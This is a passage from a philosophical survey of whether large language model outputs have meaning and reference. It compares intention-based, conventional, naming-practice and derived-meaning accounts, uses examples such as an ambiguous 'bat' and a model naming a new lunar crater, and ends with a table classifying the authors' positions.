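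*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects instead that training breaks the chain. On this view, training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The article cites ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because a chatbot can repeat published accounts without access to its own processing. The comparison to counting is also inexact, because training produces a system that uses the words again, rather than just a number.

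The article argues that outputs get their meaning from the designers' intentions instead. ChatGPT's makers built it to give true answers, much as a thermostat's makers built its display to show the temperature. In another of the article's examples, a father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account. An automatic message from a bank to "Samuel" is about only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. These are good examples of reference without an intention at the moment of use. But the argument depends on what the designers wanted the system to do. A base model's designers trained it only to continue text, so its "Paris is the capital of France" might mean nothing until later training gave the model the purpose of answering truthfully.

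### Meaning from the language itself

Green rejects Koch's argument but accepts his conclusion. The British philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Someone might utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it can be true. Dust that settled in the same shape would contain no words, because grammar did not influence where it fell. Green argues that because models are sensitive to grammar, they perform phatic acts and their words have the usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one covers words such as "and" and "every" as well as names.

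But sensitivity to grammar cannot give a model's output meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that a model could learn to continue text in an artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing. Its output could be grammatical and still mean nothing. Green can reply that English words already have conventional meanings. That seems right, but we then need a reason to count the model's output as English rather than another language with the same grammar. The obvious reason is that the model learned from English speakers, so Green's argument also depends on the model's history.

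In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Jessica Pepp takes up Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of description theories and holds that language models can refer without intentions. Her *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two sources of meaning. On a subjectivist view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On a consumerist view, they get it from the language, whatever the user has in mind. She holds that human language has both kinds of meaning and a model's output has only the second. Borrowing a name then needs no intention, because the name already has a reference in the language.

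This works best for words with one established meaning. Several places are named "Paris", including the town in Texas, so something besides the language has to determine which one an output is about.

### The case that outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* starts from ambiguities like this one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from two premises: words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models cannot have those intentions.

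To support the first premise, they imagine a woman, Sita, who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the sports bat, and on that interpretation she is right. But most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, settled what "bat" meant.

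Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and they think the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using. These intentions need not be conscious. Sita's implicit intention consists in her thought about the animal explaining what she says.

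The extension is open to doubt, because an intention may be needed to choose between two meanings without being needed for words to have any meaning. Green treats a sign with two well-established uses as ambiguous, and an ambiguous sentence is not meaningless. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or sports equipment, but not about prime numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that only an intention to use English limits the options to those two. But the bank's automatic email is in English, and the computer that wrote it intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace the email's meaning to the bank's employees, but a defender of inheritance could then trace the meaning of a model's output to the people who wrote its training text.

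In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton objects more generally to requiring that anything that uses language fit a theory of human speakers. One of his examples is a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning requires speakers to intend that someone recognise their intention, but the child communicates without intending this. The example counts against Grice's requirement but not against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions, which are modest enough for a two-year-old to have.

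They base their second premise on how models work. Tokens are often not meaningful units, training rewards only predicting tokens, and a partly random procedure picks the output. They also claim that "bat" has the same vector whatever it refers to. That is true of the starting embedding, but not of the vectors in later layers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study in which Andy Coenen and colleagues found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses.

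Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so separate clusters alone are not intentions. But if a state that stood for the animal caused a model to print "bat", the model would seem to have at least part of what they require. Training only on tokens does not rule out such states, since Othello-GPT learned only from tokens and had states that tracked the board. So on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, unlike Koch's or Pepp's, an output's meaning depends on what the model's internal states represent.

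Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that outputs seem meaningful because readers treat them as the work of a competent speaker. They call this ersatz meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant, and they may learn something true. This account explains why language models are useful, but it also implies that a chatbot that prints "Lyon is the capital of France" makes a false statement only within the reader's pretence.

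### Words without minds

Grindrod thinks the debate has often started from the wrong kind of theory, one that explains how mental states come to be about things rather than how words do. He argues that a model with only next-token training probably fails the tests for mental states. He also finds it odd to suppose that later training makes the difference, because models produced impressive text without it. But he does not conclude that their sentences are meaningless, because people who use an existing language rely on meanings that others have established. Speakers may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but a system might be able to follow those conventions without any.

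He tries this approach on two theories, beginning with Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans doubted that the intention Kripke described, to use a name as others do, was enough to preserve its reference. Marco Polo had that intention when he used "Madagascar", but he mistakenly applied the name to the island when it had referred to part of the African mainland. In 1982 Evans proposed that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers have direct dealings with the thing and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

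Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. He cites as evidence their detailed answers and experiments in which they classified names, labelling "Barbara" as a person and "UK" as a location, for example. His view accommodates the sceptics' point that models depend on people who have encountered the things they write about.

Evans required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so he needs another way to determine which Aristotle's naming practice an output belongs to. He suggests that later parts of the conversation might settle this. A consumer in a naming practice also has to store the information that goes with the name. If a model uses that information as information about Aristotle, it may have a representation of him.

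The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, requires less of the speaker. She compares words and sentence forms to a lineage of copies that people keep reproducing because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. People go on making statements partly because hearers often gain true beliefs from them. A new statement inherits this function from its lineage, regardless of what is in the speaker's mind or whether anyone believes the statement. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same lineage because training draws on a long record of people using them successfully. The ant's marks don't belong to that lineage because they resemble words only by chance.

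Grindrod does not want to say that every program that reproduces human words inherits their meaning. A bigram model, which chooses each word using only the one before it, also draws on human text. He excludes it because its statistics are too shallow to capture why people used a word, while a language model's may not be. This distinction is hard to draw without looking inside the model. If copying human words is enough to inherit their meaning, the bigram model's words should be meaningful too. If the model must also be sensitive to people's reasons for using a word, we need to know what its internal states track, and the theory no longer avoids the question of representation.

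### Libraries and new names

In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A librarian can tell visitors something of her own, while a library only gives them access to what authors have written. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic meaning from derived meaning. By their definition, only the words of an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can have basic meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has derived meaning, because Carson's words were meaningful and the copier preserved them.

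Unlike a photocopier, a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can still have derived meaning, because the model's output depends causally on whether its training text was intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of its language. If people had filled the web with gibberish, the model would have learned to produce gibberish.

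Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They again use the case of a community whose English* text looks just like ours but has different meanings. Since training on that text would produce the same model, they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But English* speakers can understand the text, so the case changes only its meaning. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from an English* book as from the matching English one, and the copy would have the book's English* meaning.

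New names pose a more serious problem for the comparison with libraries. Suppose a model checks measurements from a moon survey and finds a crater that nobody has recorded. It writes in its notes "I'll call this one Tamsin", and later "Tamsin is older than its neighbours". The second sentence seems to be true or false. But nobody who wrote the training text used "Tamsin" for that crater, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from them.

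One response is that the name "Tamsin" gets its reference from a description, such as "the crater at these coordinates", whose words have inherited reference. Kripke accepted that people can introduce names this way, and Koch thinks that models could in principle do it too. But this normally involves deciding that the name will apply to whatever fits the description, and that decision looks like an intention. Another response is that the name gets its reference from the first scientist who reads the notes and adopts the name. In that case, the notes were not about the crater until she read them, which is hard to believe if the model had already used them to plan its next measurements.

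Lederman and Mahowald argue that new names give some support to the view that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. They rely on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has them. The system need not be conscious, and its beliefs need not each correspond to a particular internal state. A model could then intend to refer to the crater even if no single vector stood for it. Someone who rejects interpretationism can offer a simpler explanation. People who write "I'll call this one" and a name usually go on to use the name, and the model has learned that pattern. This explains the words in the notes but leaves open whether "Tamsin" refers to anything.

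### Four combinations

An author can take a view about what outputs mean without taking the matching view about internal states. The table places those who commit themselves on both:

| | Some internal states have content | Internal states have no content |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are meaningful** | Piantadosi and Hill; Søgaard; Coelho Mollo and Millière, for some models | Koch, by assumption; Grindrod, for models with only next-token training; Leighton |
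| **Outputs are meaningless** | None of these authors | Hattiangadi and Schoubye; Bender and Gebru; Putnam, on his conversing machine |

The empty cell is still a possible position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would belong there if models had implicit beliefs about tokens, which they do not quite rule out. Green and Pepp belong in the top row, and Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards it, but their arguments do not depend on either column. Lederman and Mahowald's account of derived meaning does not depend on a column either, although their argument from new names points towards the left-hand one. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also belongs in the top row, and its suggestion that a model has implicitly absorbed a conception of the world favours the left-hand column. Ostertag doubts the top-row view but does not choose a column.

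A distributional account leaves different cells open depending on what it is meant to explain. If it explains what words mean, and a word's meaning is its distribution, a model that reproduces the distribution produces meaningful words, and only the top row remains open. If it explains why a model prints the words it does, both cells on the right are open, because the explanation does not involve content or reference. The cells on the left are also open, as long as the content of the internal states adds nothing to the explanation. A defender of the thesis can therefore agree with Koch that the printed "Paris" refers to a city.
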